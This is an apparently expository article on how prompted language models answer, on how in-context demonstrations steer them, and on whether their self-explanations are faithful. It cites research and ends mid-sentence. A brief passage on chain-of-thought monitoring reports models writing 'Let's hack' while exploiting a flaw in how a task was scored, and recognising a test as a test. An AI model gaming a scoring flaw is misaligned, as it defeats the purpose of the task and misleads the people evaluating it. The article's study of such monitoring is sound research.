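# Explaining Prompted Large Language Models: In-Context Learning, Rationales and the Faithfulness of Self-Explanations

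## How a prompted language model produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. When a person types a question, the model continues the text with an answer and usually gives reasons, whether or not the person asked for them. Any account a model gives of why it answered as it did is a self-explanation. Self-explanations are easy to produce and tend to read well, but it is harder to tell whether they are true, because the reader sees only the text and not the calculation that picked the answer. Judging them requires some understanding of how that calculation works.

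### From text to the next token

A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. At each step, the model outputs only a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The probability of an entire text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

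Nearly all leading models compute these probabilities with a transformer, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it a little. The list at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 96 layers and 12,288 numbers in each hidden state. Gaperon, the open model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each.

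Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. An attention head computes a weight for the current position and for every earlier one, multiplies the hidden states at those positions by a learned matrix, and adds them up in proportion to the weights. A layer runs many heads side by side. The second part, a feed-forward block, works on each position alone: it multiplies the state by one learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by another. The layer adds both results to the state it received. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the state h after layer ℓ is

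h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ).

In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues gave every later position an attention weight of zero so that a prediction can depend only on tokens that already exist. Only the last position therefore has access to the whole text, and the model makes its prediction from there. A final matrix converts that position's final hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

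That whole run, from the text to the probabilities, is called a forward pass, and it yields one token. The software picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and starts the next pass on the longer text. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 passes. If the software draws tokens at random, asking the same question again can produce a different answer and a different explanation.

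Later passes can use two things from an earlier pass, its hidden states and the token it produced. Information in the hidden states can only move up through the layers, so layer 20 can draw on what layer 19 computed at earlier positions, but layer 3 cannot. The written token, however, enters the model again at the bottom. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that written tokens are the only way for information to travel from later layers back to earlier ones, and they describe the written text as a form of working memory. A model can also combine facts inside its hidden states without writing anything down, which Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, call implicit reasoning. The number of layers limits how far that can go.

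### Prompts, demonstrations and rationales

The prompt is the text that the model is given and continues. It may contain a question, an instruction, a document, or earlier parts of a conversation. It may also contain demonstrations, which are worked examples that pair an input with its answer and sometimes include an explanation. In-context learning means doing a task from these demonstrations without changing the model's weights (the learned numbers in its matrices).

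The term became common with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) compared prompts with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The weights were identical in all three conditions, so the demonstrations affected the answers only as input to the forward pass.

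Models of that period were trained only to continue text and were poor at following instructions. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls them base models. Developers now train base models further on sample responses and human preferences to make assistants, which will usually give reasons if simply asked for them.

A rationale is text that gives reasons or steps for an answer, whether a person or a model wrote it. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, distinguish extractive rationales, which pick out words from the input, from free-text rationales. Prompted models mostly produce free-text rationales. A chain of thought is a step-by-step rationale that the model writes before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues named it in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large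 Language Models* (2022) and elicited it with demonstrations that each gave a question, then the steps, then the answer.

A reasoning model needs no such demonstrations. Its developers have trained it, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many problems, and training adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. The best-documented early case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the developers trained a first version, R1-Zero, using simple rules that rewarded a correct final answer and a format that puts the reasoning between markers. They did not reward the reasoning for being accurate. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) notes that a reasoning model still predicts one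 token after another, and that the steps appear because training rewarded them.

### One question in three orders

One problem that Wei and colleagues reprint is to count the keystrokes needed to type the numbers from 1 to 500. The options are (a) 1156, (b) 1392, (c) 1480, (d) 1562 and (e) 1788. There are 9 one-digit numbers, 90 two-digit numbers and 401 three-digit numbers, which makes 9 + 180 + 1,203 = 1,392 keystrokes, so the answer is (b).

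Suppose first that the prompt asks only for the letter. The model picks it in a single forward pass, and the question, the options, the instruction and any demonstrations could all influence the choice. The output would look the same whether the model did some of the arithmetic in its hidden states or was swayed towards (b) because the last few demonstrations all had that answer.

Now suppose the prompt asks for the steps before the letter. Once the model has written that there are 90 two-digit numbers, that sentence is part of the input to every later pass. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) defines the state of the process after any step as the prompt joined to all the steps so far. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the same process using probabilities. Given a question x, the model draws the steps r from p(r | x) and then the answer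 y from p(y | x, r). The r after the bar means the steps could have influenced the answer.

It does not mean that they did. Suppose the model mistakenly writes that there are 400 three-digit numbers instead of 401. The sum is then 1,389, which is not among the options. Later passes might correct the error, or they might produce (b), the nearest option. In the second case the answer is right, but the written steps do not lead to it. The question also stays in the input throughout, so the pass that picks the letter can draw on it directly. The hidden states may even have determined the letter before the first step appeared, in which case the steps are a post-hoc rationale even though they come before the answer.

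In the third order, the model gives the letter first and the explanation second. It draws y from p(y | x), and then an explanation z from p(z | x, y). The letter can influence the explanation, but the explanation cannot have influenced the letter, because it did not exist when the model picked the letter. If the letter had been (c), the model would have been continuing a text that already gave (c) as the answer, and a fluent argument for 1,480 would have been one likely continuation.

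| Order | Text that could have influenced the answer | Text that could not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The prompt | None: the model writes nothing else |
| Steps, then answer | The prompt and every step written before the answer | Anything written after the answer |
| Answer, then explanation | The prompt, including any request to explain | The explanation |

The request to explain is easy to overlook, but it belongs with the prompt in the last row. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, observes that when one prompt asks for both an answer and an explanation, the request can change the answer. The explanation itself cannot change the answer if it comes afterward. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of order on school-level math problems, using two large Google models of the time, LaMDA and PaLM. When the models wrote their reasoning after the answer, they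 did about as well as with no reasoning. Those models are long out of date, but the point about order follows from the architecture and also holds for current models.

A current chatbot often writes explanatory text both before and after its answer. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, then an answer, then perhaps a few paragraphs supporting it. The user may never see the chain of thought. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic display what seems to be a summary instead. A summary written for display plays no part in producing the answer, even if the chain of thought it summarizes does.

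### Why nothing guarantees the explanation

A model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer. Asking for the explanation is, in Sarkar's words, "simply another execution of the language model". Each token is a likely continuation of the preceding text, and training determines which continuations are likely. Because training mostly favors explanations that people find good, we should expect explanations to be plausible, meaning convincing to a human reader. Something further would have to make them faithful, meaning accurate about the process that produced the answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) makes the same point, that explanations given on request are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation behind the decision.

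Sarkar argues that an explanation cannot reflect the prediction process if the model has no access to information about that process. But the model does have access to some of this information, because attention at later positions draws on the hidden states at earlier ones, and those states hold intermediate results from the pass that picked the answer. Ordinary training does little to make the model use this information, though, and a reader cannot tell from the text whether it did.

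Palod and colleagues' study incidentally shows that an explanation can be persuasive even when it has little connection to how the answer was produced. They took their answers from DeepSeek-R1 but had a related model, DeepSeek V3, write the post-hoc explanations, which still made participants more willing to accept the answers.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* defends the view that none of this matters much, because people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want a justification and not a trace of the mechanism. This seems right for the keystroke problem, where anyone can check that 9 + 180 + 1,203 makes 1,392, however the model arrived at (b). A justification is less useful when the reader cannot check it, and it does not answer a question about causes. For example, a plausible argument about an applicant's experience does not help someone find out whether a hiring model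 marked the applicant down because of a foreign name.

### Why people rely on explanations anyway

Users mostly want help deciding whether to trust an answer. Sun gives the example of fact-checking, where people need to see how a verdict was reached before they can decide how far to rely on it. Auditors and regulators want a written record. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) suggests that self-explanations could help them examine automated decisions after the fact, and help the people affected contest those decisions. It adds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful self-explanation.

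Developers have used explanations to find bugs and unintended biases, and they increasingly read the chain of thought for signs of misbehavior. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning while exploiting a flaw in how a task was scored. They also describe developers learning from the reasoning that a test was broken, or that the model had recognized it as a test. The chain of thought can be incomplete and still serve these uses, as long as it includes the relevant reasoning.

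In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a model's answers, some right and some wrong. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, so at least some participants were reading them.

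Palod and colleagues gave participants entrance-exam problems in science and math that they mostly could not solve, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Without an explanation, people accepted 61% of the right answers and about 53% of the wrong ones, calculated from the published accuracy figures. A post-hoc explanation raised these to 75% and 58%, and DeepSeek-R1's full chain of thought raised them to 76% and 55%. Most of the increase was therefore in acceptance of right answers, a milder result than the paper's summary that explanations persuade people regardless of correctness. With 25 people in each group, the small rises for wrong answers could be noise, and Kim and colleagues' larger experiment is better evidence that explanations also lead people to accept wrong answers. People accepted the fewest wrong answers, about 47%, when the explanation argued both for and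 against the answer.

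## How the examples in a prompt steer the answer

In the keystroke problem, a model could pick (b) just because the last few demonstrations had that answer. People add demonstrations to show a model what task to do, but each one carries several kinds of information, any of which can affect the answer.

A prompt might list short film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and end with a review that has no label. The labelled reviews, or demonstrations, convey a format (a review, then one word), a set of labels (those two words), a kind of input (short film reviews) and a mapping from input to label (praise goes with "positive"). But the model's training data included many reviews, so it may already associate praise with "positive" and use the demonstrations only to identify the two possible replies. If the demonstrations are labelled correctly, the answer is the same whether the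 model gets the mapping from them or from its training.

Flipping the labels separates the two possibilities. Suppose the prompt labels "A dull, lifeless film" positive and "A joy from start to finish" negative, keeps this up throughout, and ends with "Warm and very funny". A model that takes the mapping from the demonstrations will answer "negative". A model that relies on what the words usually mean will answer "positive". Other edits isolate other parts of the demonstrations:

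| Change to the demonstrations | What stays intact | What the change tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of "positive" or "negative" | Format, label set, kind of input | Whether the model needs a correct mapping |
| Flipped labels | Format, label set, kind of input | Whether a consistent mapping can override the labels' usual meaning |
| "Foo" and "bar" as labels | Format, kind of input, a consistent mapping | Whether the model can learn a mapping when the labels mean nothing |
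| Random English words as labels | Format, kind of input | Whether the model needs the label set |
| Sentences from unrelated text as inputs | Format, label set | Whether the kind of input matters |
| Inputs alone, or labels alone | One half of each pair | Whether the pairing matters |

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested most of these variants in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, and 16 demonstrations per prompt. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Using unrelated sentences as inputs lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the input. Demonstrations that did not pair inputs with labels were about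 as good as none, or worse.

So these models mostly used demonstrations to identify the format, the labels and the kind of text, and got the mapping from training. Some drops were much larger than average, though. GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences. A small drop also shows only that a model did not need the mapping in the prompt. It might still be able to use a consistent, unfamiliar mapping, which random labels never provide.

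The tasks also had short lists of possible answers. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels for two models that take audio as input. Their accuracy at naming a speaker's emotion from four options hardly changed, but their transcription of speech, which has no short list of possible answers, got noticeably worse.

### Flipped labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave five families of models prompts with 16 demonstrations per class and flipped the demonstrations' labels. They scored answers against the true labels, so on a two-class task, accuracy well below 50% means the model is following the flipped mapping. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, while small models barely changed. When the team instead used "foo" and "bar" as labels, only the largest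 PaLM, with 540 billion parameters (learned weights), did better than chance at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the usual meaning of labels emerges with scale. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about chance on flipped labels. They grouped it with the "small" models because it behaved like them. Training also mattered. Versions of PaLM that Google had trained to follow instructions never fell below chance on flipped labels, although they learned arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" better than the originals did. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reported that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels.

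Newer small models are more responsive to flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight demonstrations with flipped labels, and its accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.5% with correct labels to 47.4%. The paper concludes that models of this size cannot override label meanings, partly because its "semantic override rate" was zero. But that rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, so it must be zero whenever the two differ. The accuracy figure is more informative because it shows that the model gave the flipped label about half the time.

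Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, separated the influence of the demonstrations from that of the label words' meaning in four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. They ran each prompt once with natural labels, such as "animal" and "food", and once with the labels swapped, and recorded how strongly the model preferred the label that fit the demonstrations. Half the sum of the two preferences measures the influence of the demonstrations, and half the difference measures the influence of the words' meaning. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the two were almost equal, at 1.07 for the demonstrations and 1.10 for meaning, in natural-log units. At 8 billion parameters they were 3.90 and 2.85, so with swapped labels the model favored the demonstrated answer by a factor of almost three. The change was gradual, and PaLM had not shown it at these sizes.

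Demonstrations can also have more influence than written instructions. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how language models sort political texts into categories, a job social scientists increasingly give them. When they attached the written definitions to the wrong category names, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions for only 11% of protest reports and kept to the original labels for 56%. Relabeling the demonstrations did redirect predictions. On two of their three tasks, adding the labeled examples most similar to the text being classified raised accuracy a lot, but a program that took the most common label among those examples achieved 74–93% of that gain without a language model.

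### Answer patterns and order

The labels in a prompt can mislead a model even if each one is correct. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, asked six small base models to tell dogs from cats using short descriptions. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", accuracy on dogs was between 0% and 12%, compared with 51–86% for a balanced mix. Adding one corrective demonstration just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but the same demonstration had no effect when placed first. These prompts were extreme, and a chat format considerably reduced the effect in one of the two instruction-trained models Liu tried.

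Demonstrations can also make larger models less accurate. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 88% on an image-sorting task with no demonstrations and 12% with four. Three other frontier models did not show this drop, and all four could learn arbitrary labels from the prompt. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 55.9% with demonstrations. Blocking attention from the last position to the demonstrations raised this to 59.3%, so their content was lowering the model's accuracy.

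### Saliency maps

Another approach, the saliency map, estimates how much each token in the prompt contributed to an answer. It scores tokens either by the gradient (how much the output would change if the numbers representing the token changed slightly) or by the effect of altering words. *Towards Understanding In-Context Learning with Contrastive Demonstrations and Saliency Maps* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared maps for film-review prompts before and after an edit, using 20 test reviews and four demonstrations per prompt.

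The researchers expected flipped labels to become less important in a small model, which would ignore them, and more important in a large one. In the smallest GPT-2, flipping the labels lowered their average importance score for all 20 reviews (p < 0.001). In text-davinci-002, the score rose for 16 of the 20, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Replacing words such as positive adjectives with neutral ones affected accuracy much less than flipping the labels did.

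The comparison between models is weak. Liu and colleagues used a gradient method for GPT-2 but altered words in the prompt for text-davinci-002, whose weights they could not access, so the difference could come from the method. For budget reasons, they also based each text-davinci-002 map on only five altered prompts. The GPT-2 result is clearer, but GPT-2 performed poorly at the task. Their accuracy tests are more informative. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 96% to 73% with four flipped demonstrations, and to 17% with eight.

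### Induction heads and task vectors

The oldest detailed account of how a model with fixed weights picks up a mapping from its prompt starts with copying. Given the tokens A B C A B, a model should predict C, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a pair of attention heads that does this. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the first B to the hidden state at C. In a later layer, an induction head at the second B attends to the position after the first B and raises the probability of the token there, C.

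*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning. In small models made only of attention layers, disabling most other heads seemed to improve in-context learning. Induction heads also appear abruptly during training, just as in-context learning improves. Larger models depend on them too. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites work by Crosbie and Shutova in which disabling the strongest induction heads significantly reduced performance on a range of language tasks. But exact copying cannot label a review that appears nowhere else in the prompt. The 2022 paper also measured how much earlier text helps a model predict later text, not how accurately the model performs a demonstrated task.

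In 2023, two research teams, led by Hendel and by Todd, found that a model condenses the demonstrations in its prompt into a compact internal description of the task, called a task vector or function vector. If researchers extract this vector at the end of one prompt and insert it while the model processes a prompt with no demonstrations, the model often still does the task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) disabled one group of attention heads at a time and found that function-vector heads matter more for demonstrated tasks than induction heads do. Few heads belong to both groups, and the function-vector heads sit slightly deeper in the network. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that they also develop later in training.

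Gao and Gao's circuit connects the two ideas. They used prompts in which pleasant sentences had the label "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", and traced the computation in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters:

1. In the middle layers, about twenty heads copy the class of each sentence (pleasant or unpleasant) into the hidden state at the label that follows it. That position now holds both the class and the label.
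2. At the end of the prompt, the model computes the class of the new sentence. In one of the models, two heads write this information, which Gao and Gao consider the same kind of object as a function vector.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers attend to the labels whose stored class matches, and copy them toward the output. They work like induction heads, but match on a class instead of a repeated token.
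4. About two dozen other heads push against the most recent label. Disabling them left the model biased toward whatever label came last.

To check the first step, they replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class and inserted only selected parts of the resulting activations into the original run. The change passed through the numbers that attention uses for matching, whereas when they swapped the labels instead, it passed through the numbers that attention copies. This is strong causal evidence, but only for short sentences, two classes and at most twelve demonstrations.

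### Bayesian inference and gradient descent

Two other accounts describe what the computation achieves, and are less specific about which heads do it. According to the Bayesian account, which Xie and colleagues proposed, training teaches a model many possible tasks, and demonstrations help it infer which one the prompt comes from. In simplified form, with D for the demonstrations, x for the new input, y for the answer and θ for a task,

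p(y | D, x) = Σ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D),

where the sum runs over all tasks.

Suppose ordinary sentiment labeling starts out 99 times as probable as reversed labeling, and each task produces its own kind of label 90% of the time. Each flipped demonstration multiplies the odds of the reversed task by nine. After two, the odds are 81 to 99, still slightly in favor of ordinary labeling. After three, they are 729 to 99, and the model should reverse its answers. Random labels favor each task about equally often, so their effects roughly cancel and ordinary labeling remains much more probable. The account therefore explains why flipped labels can change answers while random ones barely matter.

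Early support came from synthetic data and toy models. *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models* (2023) extended the idea to real language models and used it to choose good demonstrations. But the simple form of this account cannot explain why Liu's corrective demonstration worked when placed last but failed when placed first, because multiplying odds gives the same result in any order. Krishna Kumar also cites Falck and colleagues (2024), who found that in-context learning violates Bayesian consistency.

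Liu's own argument against the Bayesian account is less convincing. When the demonstrations had assorted nonsense labels, the models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu takes this as evidence against Bayesian inference because the labels match no coherent concept. But a Bayesian reasoner could infer the task "answer with one of these words". Liu also found that the middle layers of one model encoded the right answer before later layers overrode it. This result is striking, but the Bayesian account only predicts which answers the model gives, not what its middle layers encode.

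The gradient-descent account holds that a forward pass imitates training. Suppose each demonstration is a list of numbers xᵢ with a numerical label yᵢ, and the task is to find weights w so that w·xᵢ is close to yᵢ. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

w·x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

An attention head without the softmax can compute exactly this, with xᵢ·x as the attention weight on demonstration i and yᵢ as the value it copies. Akyürek and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues showed that attention can do this kind of fitting in linear regression problems. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that large models can learn linear classification from demonstrations labeled "foo" and "bar", which fits the idea but does not show how the models do it.

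Gao and Gao found a lookup in the language models they studied and "no step that resembles a gradient update". The two are less different than they sound, because the formula above is also a lookup, which adds up the stored labels in proportion to how well their inputs match the new one. Their result is evidence against repeated fitting, in which a model checks its errors on the demonstrations and corrects them. They also found that a class the model did not already represent clearly, such as whether a number is odd or even, never became usable however many demonstrations they added. A general learning procedure should do better. A lookup by class is currently the best-supported account of how models label short texts, though harder tasks may work differently.

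### The consequence for explanations

In most of these experiments, the models were asked only for a label, so the results do not show whether a model would report the influence of its demonstrations. They do show that this influence can be large. One of Liu's models could explain the answer "cat" by citing whiskers and purring, even though moving a single demonstration would have changed the answer to "dog". The explanation would read the same if moving the demonstration had made no difference.

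When a model explains its answer, it could in principle draw on the hidden states at the demonstrated labels. Researchers have tested whether models do this by hiding hints in the demonstrations and checking whether the explanation mentions them. A reader cannot rule out from the explanation alone that the demonstrations influenced the answer, but anyone who controls the prompt can test for it by reordering or relabeling the demonstrations and asking again.

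## Eliciting explanations with worked examples and step-by-step prompts

The demonstrations in most of those experiments contained only an input and a label. If demonstrations also contain explanations, the model will usually continue the pattern and write one for the new input. An instruction to reason step by step can also elicit an explanation, without any demonstrations. Both methods often make answers more accurate, but this does not by itself show that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

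### Three kinds of prompt

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, distinguish two ways of putting explanations into demonstrations. In explain-then-predict, the explanation comes before the answer:

> Question: A box holds 4 pens. How many pens do 3 boxes hold after 2 pens go missing? Reasoning: 3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 2 = 10. Answer: 10. Question: A crate holds 6 jars. How many jars do 5 crates hold after 3 jars break? Reasoning:

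The model continues from the last word, so it writes its steps and then a number. In predict-then-explain, the same material appears in the opposite order:

> Question: A box holds 4 pens. How many pens do 3 boxes hold after 2 pens go missing? Answer: 10, because 3 × 4 = 12 and 12 − 2 = 10. Question: A crate holds 6 jars. How many jars do 5 crates hold after 3 jars break? Answer:

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that a single fixed sentence could replace the worked examples:

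> Question: A crate holds 6 jars. How many jars do 5 crates hold after 3 jars break? Let's think step by step.

Their method runs the model twice. The first run produces the reasoning. The software then adds that reasoning to the prompt, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the second run produces the number.

The formulas for the keystroke problem, with x for the question and y for the answer, now also need D for the demonstrations and t for the step-by-step instruction:

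- Explain-then-predict: the model draws steps r from p(r | D, x), then the answer from p(y | D, x, r).
- Predict-then-explain: the model draws the answer from p(y | D, x), then an explanation z from p(z | D, x, y).
- Step-by-step instruction: the model draws steps r from p(r | x, t), then the answer from p(y | x, t, r).

The model's own explanation can affect the answer only if it comes first, so it cannot do so in predict-then-explain. But the explanations in the demonstrations are part of D, so they can affect the answer in either order. The third prompt has no demonstrations, and its instruction t can affect the answer both directly and through the steps.

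All this assumes that the software fixes each token before generating the next. Ye and Durrett used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token and never goes back. Other methods compare whole texts. Suppose that after "Answer:" the model gives 30 a probability of 0.55 and 27, the right answer, a probability of 0.45, and that the most likely explanation has a probability of 0.1 after 30 and 0.3 after 27. Greedy decoding picks 30 before generating any explanation. A search for the most probable complete text would pick 27, because 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135 is more than 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055. In that search, the explanation would help determine the answer even though it comes after the answer in the text.

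Kojima and colleagues mainly tested text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, its accuracy was 10.4% with no demonstrations and 15.6% with eight that gave only answers. Adding "Let's think step by step" without demonstrations raised accuracy to 40.7%, and eight demonstrations with written reasoning raised it to 48.7%. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without showing the model any reasoning, so the demonstrations cannot have taught it to write steps.

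The instruction did not help with commonsense questions. On one set, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On another, StrategyQA, it rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but the low first score came from the wording of the prompt. These are yes-or-no questions, so guessing should get about half right. When Kojima and colleagues changed the phrase that asks for the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it.

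### Early explanations and how people rated them

Before 2021, a model generally needed training on a large number of human explanations to explain its answers in free text. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) tested how well models could self-rationalize, or produce an answer together with a free-text explanation for it, using only a few dozen. They used a predict-then-explain format, "[answer] because [explanation]", on four tasks, including picking the more nonsensical of two sentences. They trained smaller models on 48 examples per task and gave GPT-3 between 28 and 45 of them as demonstrations.

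Three raters then judged whether each explanation justified the answer, choosing "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no", which counted as 100, 67, 33 and 0. GPT-3's explanations averaged 50.6 and human explanations 76.3. Both averages are a little high, partly because every harmless post in a task about spotting offensive posts had the same stock explanation, which GPT-3 learned to repeat for a score of 92.7. Without the harmless posts, the averages would be about 46 and 73. The raters also saw only questions that the model had answered correctly.

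*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 the correct answer to each question and prompted it to explain why that answer was correct. The quality of the demonstrations made a large difference. When the demonstrations used explanations from ECQA, a set of commonsense questions that crowdworkers had explained, raters preferred the crowdworkers' explanations to GPT-3's by 52.7% to 34.4%, with the rest tied. When the researchers wrote better demonstrations themselves, raters preferred the two about equally often.

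Wiegreffe and colleagues then used GPT-3 to generate five explanations for each question, one by greedy decoding and four by random sampling. All three raters accepted the greedy explanation for 46.3% of the commonsense questions, and at least one of the five for 79.5%. To select acceptable explanations automatically, the team trained a second model on raters' verdicts. All three raters accepted this model's selection for 59.9% of questions, compared with 52.0% for the explanation to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability.

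This method selects explanations that people approve of, so it improves plausibility without checking how the model reaches its answers. In an appendix to the same paper, GPT-3 got only 50.8% of the commonsense questions right when asked directly. Raters judged its explanations of the correct answers about equally good whether or not GPT-3 would have chosen those answers itself. An explanation of an answer the model would not have chosen cannot describe how it chose. Current models write far better explanations than GPT-3 did, but high plausibility ratings still don't establish whether an explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

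### Accuracy and errors in each order

Ye and Durrett compared demonstrations without explanations, with explanations before the answer, and with explanations after it on three tasks. Synth contains questions about short lists of invented facts, such as who hangs out with a student. AdvHotpot contains questions that require combining two paragraphs, with misleading paragraphs mixed in. E-SNLI requires deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the accuracy of each format in percent.

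| Model | Synth | AdvHotpot | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5 / 29.6 / 40.2 | 49.7 / 52.6 / 43.3 | 44.0 / 39.3 / 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | 49.5 / 47.1 / 51.3 | 49.1 / 54.1 / 48.7 | 43.3 / 40.4 / 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | 54.8 / 58.5 / 53.6 | 53.2 / 58.2 / 51.5 | 56.8 / 41.8 / 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 / 86.9 / 81.1 | 77.7 / 82.4 / 77.2 | 69.1 / 75.6 / 69.4 |

Only text-davinci-002 gained on all three tasks from explaining before answering. For the other models the effect depended on the task, and InstructGPT lost 15 points on E-SNLI. When it explained after answering, text-davinci-002 scored 81.1% on Synth, nine points higher than with plain demonstrations. Because decoding was greedy, the explanations it generated could not have affected its answers, so the gain must have come from the explanations in the demonstrations.

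Ye and Durrett also checked whether the explanations were factual, meaning that they agreed with the input, and consistent, meaning that they implied the model's answer. In one AdvHotpot example, a manga called *Seito Shokun!* ran to 24 volumes and a different work ran to 64, according to the input. InstructGPT wrote that *Seito Shokun!* had 64 chapters and answered 64. This explanation was consistent but not factual, and a reader who trusted it would not notice the error. In another example, the model correctly wrote that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808 but answered that Atzerodt was older, so the explanation was factual but inconsistent.

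On Synth, when InstructGPT answered first, 95.2% of its explanations were consistent but only 51.6% were factual. When it explained first, 64.8% were consistent and 72.8% were factual. Explanations may have been more consistent after the answer because the model could fit them to text it had already written. But answering first does not always improve consistency. On AdvHotpot, 82.0% of explanations were consistent when the answer came first and 91.2% when the explanation did.

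Factual explanations mostly accompanied right answers, so the researchers used factuality to choose among answers. On Synth, they checked InstructGPT's five most probable answers in turn and selected the first whose explanation did not misstate the input. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. The explanations still came after the answers and did not affect how the model ranked them, but they now determined which answer the user would see.

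An explanation can have both properties and still be unfaithful. A model could pick a name for some other reason, then accurately quote the two facts that point to it. An inconsistent explanation is more informative, because an answer that contradicts the written steps cannot have followed from them.

### Demonstrations with invalid reasoning

If a model learns how to reason from the demonstrations, bad reasoning in them should seriously harm its performance. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested this by rewriting the demonstrations for GSM8K so that the answers stayed right but the steps no longer led to them. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid steps are 42 − 32 = 10, 10 + 35 = 45 and 45 − 6 = 39, where nothing in the problem explains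 the 6.

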